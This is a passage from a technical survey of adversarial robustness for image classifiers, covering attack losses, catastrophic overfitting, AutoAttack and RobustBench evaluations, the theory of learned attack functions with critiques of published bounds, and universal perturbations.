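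Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement over cross-entropy to smaller rounding errors. This is plausible for the level-set network but less convincing for the usual gap of two or three points. Adversarially trained networks often assign probabilities far from 0 or 1 under attack, and 32-bit arithmetic is accurate in that range. With more than two classes, rescaling the scores also changes how much each competing class contributes to the gradient, which could improve the attack even without rounding errors. Running the attacks in 64-bit arithmetic could help distinguish between the two explanations.

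Robey and colleagues' examples showed that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, measured how often this happens on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For one network, a Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed. PGD had reached a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average there, so it came closer to the pointwise maximum even though it was the worse attack by robust accuracy. Such cases made up 1.5% to 3% of the images across their tests.

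Margin losses also have weaknesses. They ignore most of the scores, and on all five MNIST networks that Yu and colleagues tested, attacks using the margin loss or the DLR loss left higher robust accuracy than attacks using cross-entropy. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded on 54.71% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Only PGD succeeded on a further 1.84%, and only the Carlini-Wagner attack on another 1.57%, so running both and counting any success gives 58.12%.

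### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also make the attack it uses unreliable. Training with one-step FGSM is popular because it needs far less computation than training with PGD. For a time, the network may become more robust to both attacks. Then its accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse while its accuracy under FGSM stays high, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two attacks can disagree so strongly. Suppose a perturbation δ between 0 and ε raises the loss by 4(δ/ε)(1 − δ/ε). The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to ε, where the increase is zero. PGD with small steps finds the peak at ε/2, where the increase is 1. Training on FGSM examples measures the loss only at ε, so it doesn't penalize the peak at ε/2. Mądry and colleagues saw networks overfit to FGSM in this way at large radii. At smaller radii the loss was often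 close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD.

Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixels. They measure the concentration with a version of the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread out:

PR₁ = (‖g‖1/‖g‖2)².

PR₁ equals the number of pixel values n if all gradient entries have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. When no entry is zero, the cosine of the angle between FGSM's step and the gradient is √(PR₁/n). For example, if an image has 3,072 pixel values and the gradient has one entry of 1 and 3,071 entries of 0.001, PR₁ is about 16.5 and the angle is 86°. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, so most of its movement is in directions where the loss is almost flat.

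The linear approximation of the loss is less reliable over such a long step. At ε = 8/255, an FGSM step on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. With the same ε, a single step from the dual-norm formula has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.35 for p = 32, 0.64 for p = 8 and 0.03 for p = 2.

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with such attacks for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), using different values of p. With p of 32 or more, the network was at first more robust to 50-step PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, but it later suffered the collapse. Lower values of p prevented the collapse but made the network less robust. They therefore adjust p during training, lowering it when the gradient becomes concentrated and raising it when the gradient spreads out.

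The experiment supports a link between p and the collapse, but concentration may not be the cause. At a fixed ε, lowering p also shrinks the ball, so the network trains on weaker perturbations. Comparing different values of p at the same ℓ2 length would better test whether concentration is responsible. Mehouachi and Jabari also found that the gradient's norm rose when the collapse began, but this could as easily be a symptom of the collapse as a cause.

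You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack and change the training loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature with respect to them is at most ½ in any direction. A second-order Taylor expansion therefore gives

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + d·∇L + ¼‖d‖2²,

where d = f(x + δ) − f(x) is the change in the scores and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at x. If a perturbation moves the scores of a two-class model from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the first class is correct, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. The bound is 1.73.

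Minimising the bound penalises large changes in the scores as well as a high loss. In one version of the method, training starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary loss, because the bound can be too pessimistic once the network is robust. You and Lee report that this made networks trained with existing one-step methods more robust and their loss smoother. But the bound applies only to the δ that the attack supplies. If FGSM misses the worst perturbation, the loss at that perturbation can still exceed the bound.

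Other remedies are to start FGSM from a random point, reuse perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points, or penalise differences between the gradients at x and at a nearby random point. The penalty encourages the gradient to stay nearly constant near x, which makes a single step more accurate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since each attack misses different examples, researchers now usually estimate robust accuracy with several attacks together. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It counts an image as robust only if all four of its components fail:

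- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run once without restarts.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, run towards nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, also run towards nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

The last component can succeed even when the gradient gives no useful information. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so a defender cannot report results from an attack weakened by a poorly chosen step size.

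Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defences without random components. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Even small cuts to AutoAttack raise the measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and reduced the number of steps from 100 to 40, among other savings, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the standard ones.

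RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger known evaluation. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, in its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The top-ranked model, a 2024 wide residual network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images and 73.71% under attack. The corresponding figures for Mądry and colleagues' entry are 87.14% and 44.04%.

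Some entries show how much AutoAttack can miss when nobody adapts it to the defence.

| Defence | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known figure | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a smooth approximation of the added operation |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | adversarial examples made on the network it was based on |
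| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seemed to improve the leading network by 1.57 points. Under the adapted attack, MeanSparse scored 0.61 points below that network, so the apparent improvement came at least partly from a gradient that was harder to use. Transferred examples lowered the neural ODE's figure because their gradients came from a different network, where the ODE component could not interfere.

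Every robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true value. The gap is usually unknown, but a verifier has bounded it for one small network on RobustBench. This network classifies 44.73% of images correctly without an attack and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and the verifier proved that at least 32.24% are robust. AutoAttack therefore overestimates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is encouraging, but the network has only five layers and was trained to be easy to verify, so the result is weak evidence about the networks at the top of the table.

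Recent attacks have brought measured robust accuracy somewhat below AutoAttack's figures. Liu and colleagues' SDM first lowers the probability of the correct class. Then, in several stages, it lowers the probabilities of the less likely incorrect classes so that the most likely one can overtake the correct class. On eight combinations of data set and training method, SDM alone succeeded 0.25 percentage points less often than AutoAttack on average, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 percentage points. These results are for networks that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, not the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. SDM also isn't always stronger than APGD. On one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%.

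### The best of many attacks as a reference

AutoAttack gives one number at one radius. AttackBench measures how close an individual attack comes to the best result found by more than 100 attack implementations, over a whole range of radii. For each image, Cinà and colleagues record the shortest successful perturbation that any of them found. These distances define an imaginary best attack. If ε₀ is the smallest radius at which this attack reduces accuracy to zero, an attack's local optimality is

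(accuracy without attack × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (accuracy without attack × ε₀ − area under the best curve).

Each curve plots robust accuracy against ε from 0 to ε₀. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the best known distances are 0.02 and 0.04. An attack finds 0.03 and 0.04. With ε₀ = 0.04, the area under the curve is 0.03 for the best known distances and 0.035 for this attack, so its local optimality is (0.04 − 0.035)/(0.04 − 0.03) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known distance on every image. Global optimality is the average of local optimality over several models.

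To make the comparison fair, AttackBench limits how many forward and backward passes an attack may run and keeps the best perturbation it finds. Many implementations return only the last perturbation, which can be worse. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors and large differences between implementations of the same attack. A weak result may therefore come from the code rather than the gradient or the loss.

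Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built new attacks by recombining the parts of known ones. They used four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables that keeps pixels in range. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Their reference, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, is the lowest model accuracy that any of these attacks achieved at each budget, where the budget includes both computing time and the size of the perturbation.

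Taking the lower envelope of accuracy curves can give a weaker attack than choosing the best result for each image, as AttackBench does. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PGD left 43.45% accuracy and the Carlini-Wagner attack left 43.72%, so their lower envelope is 43.45%. Choosing the better attack for each image lowers accuracy to 41.88%.

Across seven data sets, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks depended heavily on the data, the limits on the attacker and whether the model was adversarially trained. The best attack on one model is therefore a poor substitute for the maximum on another. Both references are also limited by the attacks they include, so an adversarial example that no attack finds affects neither score.

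## Theory: replacing the search at each input by one attack function

PGD and the other attacks tested so far start a new search for every input. The attacker can instead train one attack function, which maps inputs and labels to perturbations, and then evaluate it at each new input without computing gradients of the model under attack. No attack function can achieve a higher average loss than the exact pointwise attack, and how close one can come depends on the class of functions the attacker considers.

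### The definition and its upper limit

Haldar and Song start from a class F of maps λ that satisfy ‖λ(x, y)‖p ≤ ε for every input x and label y. F could contain all continuous maps, for example, or all maps that a network of a certain size can compute. Their ℓp function attack is the map in F with the highest average loss:

λ* = argmax of E[L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y)] over all λ in F,

where E is the average over the data distribution.

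Take any λ in F. At each pair (x, y), λ(x, y) is one of the perturbations in the ball, so the loss it causes is at most the largest loss in the ball. Averaging both sides over the data gives

E[L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y)] ≤ E[max of L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε].

This holds for every map in F, including the best one. Haldar and Song use this inequality in the proof of their Theorem 2.1, but the inequality does not depend on that theorem's mistaken claim about gradient flow.

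The right-hand side contains the true maximum at each input. PGD may not reach that maximum, so a trained attack function can beat PGD without contradicting the inequality. A function can also cause more errors than the exact pointwise attack on cross-entropy, because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy does not always change the prediction.

### When a map reaches the limit

On a finite data set, the attack function can be a lookup table that stores the worst perturbation for each pair (x, y). Its average loss then equals the average of the pointwise maxima. But the table gives no perturbation for a new input, and filling it requires the separate searches that the attacker wanted to avoid.

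For a continuous data distribution, the map must also be measurable. Roughly, this means that for any ordinary region, such as a box, the set of inputs whose perturbations fall in that region has a well-defined probability. Otherwise, the perturbed inputs would have no well-defined distribution. A continuous loss has at least one maximiser in the ball around each input, but there may be several, and choosing among them arbitrarily at each input could produce a map that isn't measurable.

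With one pixel, we can avoid the problem by choosing the leftmost maximiser. This maximiser is at most t exactly when the highest loss over perturbations from −ε to t equals the highest loss over the whole ball. Both maxima change continuously with x, so the inputs where they are equal form a closed set, and closed sets have well-defined probabilities. With more pixels, we can choose the maximiser with the smallest δ₁, break ties by the smallest δ₂, and so on. Mathematicians call such a choice a measurable selection.

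*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a measurable map attains the pointwise maximum under an ℓ∞ limit if the loss and the model are continuous. With the inequality above, this implies that the two maxima are equal when F contains every measurable map. The result covers ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, since these are continuous even where their gradients jump.

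The loss need not be continuous for this argument. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, choose a worst perturbation measurably for any upper semicontinuous loss on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Such a loss may jump, but its value at a jump must be at least as high as the values it approaches nearby. Without this condition, there may be no maximiser. For example, a loss that rises towards the edge of the ball but drops to zero at the edge gets arbitrarily close to its upper limit without reaching it.

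The equality also holds for error rates. For two-class problems with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that measurable maps, one for each label, can reach the same error rate as separate attacks on every input. A set can be Borel measurable while the set of all points within ε of it is not. For such a decision region, the share of inputs that an attacker can push into error is undefined under the usual definitions. Pydi and Jog solve this by assigning probabilities to a larger collection of sets. The problem doesn't arise for ordinary trained networks, because their scores are continuous.

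### The same attack as a shift of the data

An attack function moves every input by at most ε, so it turns the data distribution into one at most ε away in ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest r for which we can rearrange one distribution into the other without moving any part of it further than r.

Suppose half the data lie at 0 and half at 10, and an attacker moves the first half to 2. The average movement is 1, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 2. An attacker limited to an average movement of 1, as in the distributional attacks that He, Sutter and Gonon describe, could make this shift. An ∞-Wasserstein limit of 1 rules it out because that limit, like a pointwise limit, applies to every part of the data.

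The highest average loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution equals the average, over inputs, of the highest loss within ε of each input. An attacker can reach this value by moving every input to the point within ε where its loss is highest. No allowed shift gives a higher average loss, because each one moves every part of the data by at most ε. The attacker must shift the inputs of each label separately, since the attack can't change labels.

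Pydi and Jog compare three kinds of attacker. One uses a map, another draws a perturbation at random from a distribution that depends on the input and label, and the third shifts the data distribution directly. Each has at least as much freedom as the one before. For example, if all the data lie at 0, a map has to send them all to the same point, while the other two attackers can send half to −1 and half to 1. But the average loss over those two points can't exceed the larger of the two losses, so splitting the data doesn't help the attacker. Pydi and Jog prove that all three attackers reach the same highest average loss when the loss is upper semicontinuous. Liu and colleagues prove that pointwise attacks and distribution shifts are equally strong for continuous losses with real-valued labels, as in regression.

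This form is useful mainly for proofs. For example, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses ∞-Wasserstein balls to connect the problem of finding a robust classifier with a dual problem in which an adversary chooses the data distribution.

### What restrictions cost

Restricting the class of attack functions cannot raise the highest average loss the attack can reach. The simplest class contains the constant maps, which are the universal perturbations. A larger class contains all maps that depend only on x (label-blind maps), and a still larger one contains all maps that depend on x and y.

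Consider logistic regression with one input and a coefficient of 1, so that the score is x. Suppose x is always 0, both labels are equally likely and ε = 1. Without an attack, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for either label. The pointwise attack lowers the score to −1 for label 1 and raises it to 1 for label 0, which gives a loss of 1.313 either way. A label-blind map must use the same perturbation for both labels. Moving the score to 1 raises the loss to 1.313 for label 0 but lowers it to 0.313 for label 1, so the average is 0.813. Moving it to −1 gives the same average, and anything in between gives less. The best label-blind map achieves 19% of the rise in average loss that the pointwise attack achieves.

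With a single input value, constant maps and label-blind maps are the same. To distinguish them, let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is 1 in 90% of cases at x = 1 and 0 in 90% of cases at x = −1. The coefficient and ε are still 1.

| Allowed maps | Best perturbation | Average loss | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.413 | 0% |
| Constant | −1 everywhere (or 1 everywhere) | 0.510 | 23% |
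| x alone | −1 at x = 1, and 1 at x = −1 | 0.693 | 66% |
| x and y | −1 for label 1, and 1 for label 0 | 0.837 | 100% |

The label-blind map does much better here than in the first example because x usually reveals the label. If x always determined the label, a label-blind map could in principle match the pointwise attack by computing the label from x and applying the right perturbation. Most photographs nearly determine their labels. But such a map must contain a good classifier of its own, which makes it harder to learn.

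In this example, a map that depends only on y also reaches the maximum, because the model is linear and has two classes. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, express the same attack as a change to the classifier's score, from s to s − yε‖w‖q, where the label y is ±1. They point out that the changed score has to depend on y as well as x.

The cost of ignoring the label has a simple formula for linear regression. As before, r = β·x − y is the residual, and under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change the prediction by up to T = ε‖β‖1 in either direction. At a given x, the pointwise attack reaches an average loss of E[(|r| + T)²], where the average is over the possible values of y. A label-blind map must choose one direction for all of them, and its best average is E[r²] + 2T|E[r]| + T². The difference is

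2T(E|r| − |E[r]|).

The gap between the pointwise attack and the label-blind map is zero if the residual always has the same sign at that x, and largest when positive and negative residuals balance. With the earlier values β = (3, −4, 1) and ε = 0.3, T is 2.4. If the residual is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected squared loss is 11.56 under the pointwise attack and 6.76 under the label-blind map.

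Haldar and Song's attack networks for classification have a separate output branch for each label. Their regression network receives only x, however, so noise in y can keep the loss it achieves below the pointwise maximum, no matter how large the network is.

Khim and Loh also study an attacker who, unlike the pointwise one, may choose a different perturbation for each path through the network from input to output. This attacker's loss is an upper bound on the pointwise maximum, whereas every attack function gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be loose. In the two-neuron network from the section on exact computation, the true maximum margin is 0.5, but letting each neuron have its own perturbation gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and so a margin of 2.5.

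### Why the ideal map jumps

For a regression model f(x) = x with target 0 and squared error, the loss is x². The attacker increases the loss by moving x away from zero, so the best attack function is λ(x) = ε sign(x). As x increases through zero, the best perturbation jumps from −ε to ε, although the loss is smooth. The two perturbations are equally good at x = 0, and a different one is better on each side.

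For a continuous loss, the ideal map can jump only at such a tie. Suppose a sequence of inputs approaches x and their worst perturbations approach some δ. Since the maximum loss changes continuously, δ is a worst perturbation at x. If x has only one, the worst perturbations along any sequence of inputs approaching x converge to it, so the map is continuous there.

Ties also occur in classification. In the earlier three-class example, the correct class has score 0 and the rival classes have scores x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ − 3x₂ − 2. With an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the best perturbation is (−1, −1) when x₁ + x₂ is below about 0.505 and (1, 1) when it is above. On the line between these two regions, the attacker switches from one rival class to the other, and the perturbation changes sign in both pixels.

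Haldar and Song reach a similar description by following gradient flow. They divide the inputs into regions whose paths lead to the same critical point, and state that the attack is smooth inside each region, but it can have kinks there. For example, if the loss is 1 − x², the paths from all inputs lead to the peak at zero, so there is only one region. The attack moves inputs further than ε from the peak by ε, and moves closer inputs to the peak. It therefore has a kink at distance ε from the peak. In this example, dividing the region further makes the attack smooth inside each part.

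### How well a network can approximate the map

Haldar and Song describe such maps with a piecewise Hölder class. For a smoothness ω of at most 1, a function h is Hölder if |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖∞^ω for some constant C. With ω = 1, the function changes at a limited rate. A larger ω places the same kind of condition on derivatives, so with ω = 2 the gradient changes at a limited rate. A piecewise Hölder function satisfies the condition inside each piece of the input space but may jump between pieces.

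The definition allows any division into pieces, even one whose boundaries fill the whole space. But the proof of the approximation theorem assumes that the boundaries have at least one dimension fewer than the input space, like curves in a plane.

The theorem considers data with intrinsic dimension d, which may be much smaller than the number of pixel values. If the data lie along a smooth curve, for example, d is 1 in any number of pixels. For any small error η, there is a ReLU network with these properties:

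- Its depth is fixed, and its width and number of non-zero weights are of order η^(−d/ω).
- It differs from the ideal map by at most η in every pixel, except on a small set of inputs.
- The exceptional set has a probability of at most a constant times η^(1/ω).

As the network size N grows, the error shrinks like N^(−ω/d) and the exceptional set like N^(−1/d). If ω = 2 and d = 2, halving the error takes twice as many weights, and halving the exceptional set takes four times as many. If d = 30 instead, the factors are about 33,000 and one billion. If the ideal map has no jumps, there is no exceptional set.

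The proof covers the input space with small cubes. In each cube that does not touch a jump, the network approximates a polynomial that is close to the ideal map. The network is not built to approximate the map in cubes that touch a jump, and these cubes form the exceptional set. For cubes of side s in D dimensions, about s^(−(D−1)) cubes touch a jump and each has volume s^D, so their total volume is proportional to s.

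The last step treats this volume as a probability. That is justified if the data have a bounded density over all D dimensions, but then d equals D and the advantage of a low intrinsic dimension disappears. Data on a lower-dimensional set occupy no volume, and much of the data could lie close to a jump even if this volume is small. Assuming directly that the probability of an input within distance s of a jump is at most a constant times s would fix this step.

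Some exceptional set is unavoidable because ReLU networks are continuous, and any continuous map differs from ε sign(x) by at least ε somewhere near zero. But the resulting reduction in average loss can be very small. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build a ramp that rises from −ε at x = −s to ε at x = s and is constant elsewhere. With x uniform between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the ideal map has an average loss of 1.083. The ramp reaches 1.065 with s = 0.1 and 1.082 with s = 0.01. Narrowing the ramp requires larger weights but no additional neurons.

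We can turn the theorem into a guarantee on the average loss under an ℓ∞ limit. Let K be the largest ℓ1 norm of the input gradient at any allowed point, and let B be the largest possible gap between two losses in the same ball. If q is the probability of the exceptional set, and the attacker clips the network's output to the ball, the average loss falls short of the pointwise maximum by at most

Kη + Bq.

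For a map with jumps and ω above 1, the second term shrinks more slowly as the network grows, so extra smoothness between the jumps does not improve the guaranteed rate. The ramp is a simple case where a network can do much better, but we cannot infer from it how complicated the jumps are for a real image classifier.

### Training the model and the attack together

Haldar and Song also consider adversarial training as a game in which one network attacks another. They prove that, with n training examples, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds that of the best robust model by less than about n^(−2/(2+r)), where r is slightly larger than the larger of the model's and the attack's d/ω. The same rate applies to the gap between the trained attack and the best attack. They assume that the best robust model is Hölder and the best attacks are piecewise Hölder, that the loss changes at a limited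 rate with the model and the attack, and that the variance of certain loss differences is at most a constant times their mean. They also assume that a small error in the model or the attack changes the average loss by only the order of the error squared, apart from a term for the exceptional set. The networks must grow with n at a prescribed rate, and training must come very close to the best result on the sample. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data when d/ω = 5, where the rate is about n^(−2/7), and about 66,000 times as much when d/ω = 30.

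In practice, Haldar and Song alternate between updating the model and updating the attack, and justify this by saying that the solution of the game is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. Such an equilibrium does not always exist. For example, a regression model f(x) = x − θ with a single training point x = 0, y = 0 and ε = 1 has loss (δ − θ)² under an attack δ. The most robust choice is θ = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. But if the attacker plays δ = 1, the loss is lower at θ = 1, after which the attacker does better with δ = −1, and the two sides keep switching. Pydi and Jog prove that an equilibrium exists for two-class problems when the classifier can use any decision region and the attacker can use any shift within the ∞-Wasserstein limit, but their result does not automatically extend to networks of a fixed size.

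### GENADA's bound

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a network called a generator to attack time-series classifiers, and offer a bound on how far it falls short of the pointwise attack. They make three assumptions. The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is Lipschitz on the ball with constant M. For any η > 0, some setting of the generator's weights comes within η of the worst perturbation at every input. Finally, the training objective J, which is the generator's average attack loss, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. This condition says that half the squared length of J's gradient is at least μ times the distance of J from its target value. If training stops where the length of the gradient is at most τ, the claimed bound is

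average shortfall ≤ Mη²/2 + τ²/(2μ).

The paper writes L for M. The first term is for imperfect approximation and the second for imperfect training.

The second assumption fails wherever the ideal map jumps. A continuous generator approximating ε sign(x) has a worst-case error of at least ε, so the assumption is false for any η smaller than ε. Baronov and colleagues appeal to universal approximation theorems, but the uniform versions apply to continuous targets. After training, they replace the generator's final tanh with sign, which allows jumps but also forces every perturbation to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, so the generator misses any maximum in the interior. Their generator also receives only x, not the label. In the logistic example with x = 0, the worst perturbation is −1 for one label and 1 for the other, so any single output is at least 1 away from one of them.

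The proof has a separate error, which matters even if the approximation is uniform. Let δ* be the worst perturbation at some input, G the generator's output there and g the gradient of the loss at δ*. The Lipschitz condition gives both an upper and a lower bound on the loss at G:

- The loss at G is at most the loss at δ*, plus g·(G − δ*), plus Mη²/2.
- The loss at G is at least the loss at δ*, plus g·(G − δ*), minus Mη²/2.

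Baronov and colleagues use the upper bound. Since δ* is a maximum, g·(G − δ*) is zero or negative, and they conclude that the shortfall is at most Mη²/2. But an upper bound on the generator's loss can't show that this loss is high. The lower bound gives the correct result:

shortfall ≤ −g·(G − δ*) + Mη²/2 ≤ ‖g‖q η + Mη²/2.

At a maximum inside the ball, g is zero and the original bound is right. At a maximum on the boundary, the gradient usually points outwards, and the extra term can be much larger than Mη²/2 when η is small.

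A linear loss shows this most clearly. If the loss is 3δ and ε = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1. A generator that returns 0.9 has an error of η = 0.1, and the resulting loss is 0.3 below the maximum. The gradient is constant, so M = 0 and the first term of GENADA's bound is zero. The corrected bound gives exactly 0.3. For any linear loss, an error of η can reduce the rise in loss by up to a fraction η/ε of its maximum.

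The same problem affects Haldar and Song's convergence theorem, which assumes the squared relationship instead of proving it. Two-class logistic regression violates this assumption, because the worst perturbation always lies on the boundary and the gradient there is not zero. Replacing the squared error with the error itself would fix the assumption, but the proof would no longer give the stated rate.

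GENADA's optimisation term also depends on a strong assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It implies that any point where J's gradient vanishes is at least as good as the target, so training can't stop at a poor solution. The condition fails, for example, if the loss is x², the inputs are symmetric around zero and the generator is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because J's gradient is zero when all the network's weights and biases are zero, even though the network then returns no perturbation. Training from random weights would normally avoid this point, but the theorem requires the condition at every setting of the weights.

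Baronov and colleagues also describe a version of GENADA trained to copy the perturbations of an iterative gradient attack by minimising the squared difference. For a generator that does not see the label, this objective can be worse than maximising the attack loss directly. In the logistic example with x = 0, the gradient attack produces −1 and 1 equally often, so the output with the smallest mean squared error is their average, zero, which leaves the loss at 0.693. The same generator trained to maximise the attack loss would output either −1 or 1 and raise the loss to 0.813.

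## Experiments: learned attack functions scored against per-input attacks

No attack function can achieve a higher average loss than the exact pointwise attack, but experiments almost never include the exact attack. They compare a trained attack function with an approximation such as FGSM or PGD, and the trained function sometimes achieves a higher average loss than the approximation.

### How an attack network is trained

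An attack network G takes an input x, and sometimes its label, and returns one raw number per pixel. The attacker then has to fit these numbers into the ball. For an ℓ∞ limit, a common choice is

δ = ε tanh(G(x)),

since tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Other methods clip the raw numbers to ±ε or, for ℓ2, rescale them to length ε. Some early methods have no firm limit and only penalise large perturbations during training.

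In each training step, the attacker adds the network's perturbations to a batch of inputs, runs the target model on the result and computes the loss. The gradient then passes back through the target, whose weights stay frozen, and on into G. By the chain rule, the loss changes with a weight w of G at the rate

Σ gᵢ · ∂δᵢ/∂w,

where g is the input gradient at x + δ. The attacker adjusts all of G's weights to raise the average loss. PGD uses g to improve the perturbation at a single input. Here the same gradient changes weights that affect the perturbation at every input, and after training a new input needs only a forward pass through G. For adversarial training, the attacker and the defender update G and the target in turn.

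Squashing can slow training. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so a pixel at 99% of its limit responds to the gradient only 2% as strongly as a pixel at zero, and it comes back slowly if it has gone to the wrong limit. With clipping, a raw value beyond the limit gets no gradient. PGD can move a pixel back from the wrong limit in its next step.

G uses the same weights for every input, so raising the loss on one input may lower it on another. Suppose the target has two classes and there are two inputs. With the first setting of G's weights, the correct class leads by 4 on one input and trails by 10 on the other. With the second setting, it trails by 0.5 on both. The average cross-entropy is 5.01 for the first setting and 0.97 for the second, so maximising it selects the first, which fools the target on only one input. In GENADA, Baronov and colleagues instead minimise the cross-entropy on the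 wrong label. That average is 2.01 for the first setting and 0.47 for the second, so minimising it selects the second, which fools the target on both inputs. For a single input, the two objectives agree because both improve as the correct class's lead shrinks.

### One perturbation for every image

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a universal perturbation v from 10,000 images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with v = 0 and went through the images one by one. If v did not change the prediction for an image, they looked for the shortest extra perturbation that did, added it to v and projected v back onto the ℓp ball. They repeated the pass until v fooled the network on enough of the images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this a meta-attack because it runs an ordinary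 per-image attack inside a loop.

The table gives fooling rates for an ℓ∞ radius of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network attacked | Images used to build v | 50,000 new images | Same v on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 56–73% |
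| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The perturbations work almost as well on new images as on those used to build them. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of new images.

These rates seem surprising given the logistic example with two input values, where the best constant perturbation achieved only 23% of the possible rise in loss. The number of classes explains part of the difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their GoogLeNet perturbation moved most images into a few "dominant labels". If a constant perturbation sends every image to the same class, it changes half of the predictions when there are two equally common classes and 99.9% when there are 1,000. A high fooling rate on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that a constant comes close to the pointwise maximum of the loss. Per-image attacks usually leave undefended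 networks with almost no correct predictions, so the constant probably also fools the network on fewer images than they do.

Training on universal perturbations made VGG-F only slightly more robust. After five more epochs with perturbations added to about half of the training images, a newly computed universal perturbation still had a fooling rate of 76.2%.

Later methods need less data, and one uses no images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another that computes the perturbation from the singular vectors of the Jacobian matrices of a network's hidden layers. These vectors are the directions in which a small change to the input changes those layers most. The method achieves fairly high fooling rates with only a few images.

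### Adversarial Transformation Networks and AdvGAN

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained attack networks whose output depends on the input image. For MNIST they trained ten, each meant to make the target classifier output a particular wrong digit. The training loss combines a penalty on the distance between the altered image and the original, weighted by β, with a term that pushes the target to rank the chosen digit first and keep the other digits in their original order.

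With β = 0.01, three network designs succeeded on 62% to 69% of images. With β = 0.001, they succeeded on 89% to 96%, but the digits were visibly more distorted. The attacks have no fixed radius, so these success rates aren't directly comparable with those of a pointwise attack. The objective also differs from maximising the loss because it rewards leaving most of the target's output unchanged.

The attacks were much less effective against models they were not trained on. One attack network succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own target but on 8% to 29% against four other classifiers, including one with the same architecture but different starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success from 16% to 35% on one of the two remaining classifiers and from 29% to 64% on the other.

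On ImageNet, one of Baluja and Fischer's networks learned to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph. When the chosen class was "soccer ball", the pattern was a faint piece of a soccer ball. The network's output could depend on x, so it could have produced a different perturbation for each image, but training led it close to a universal one.

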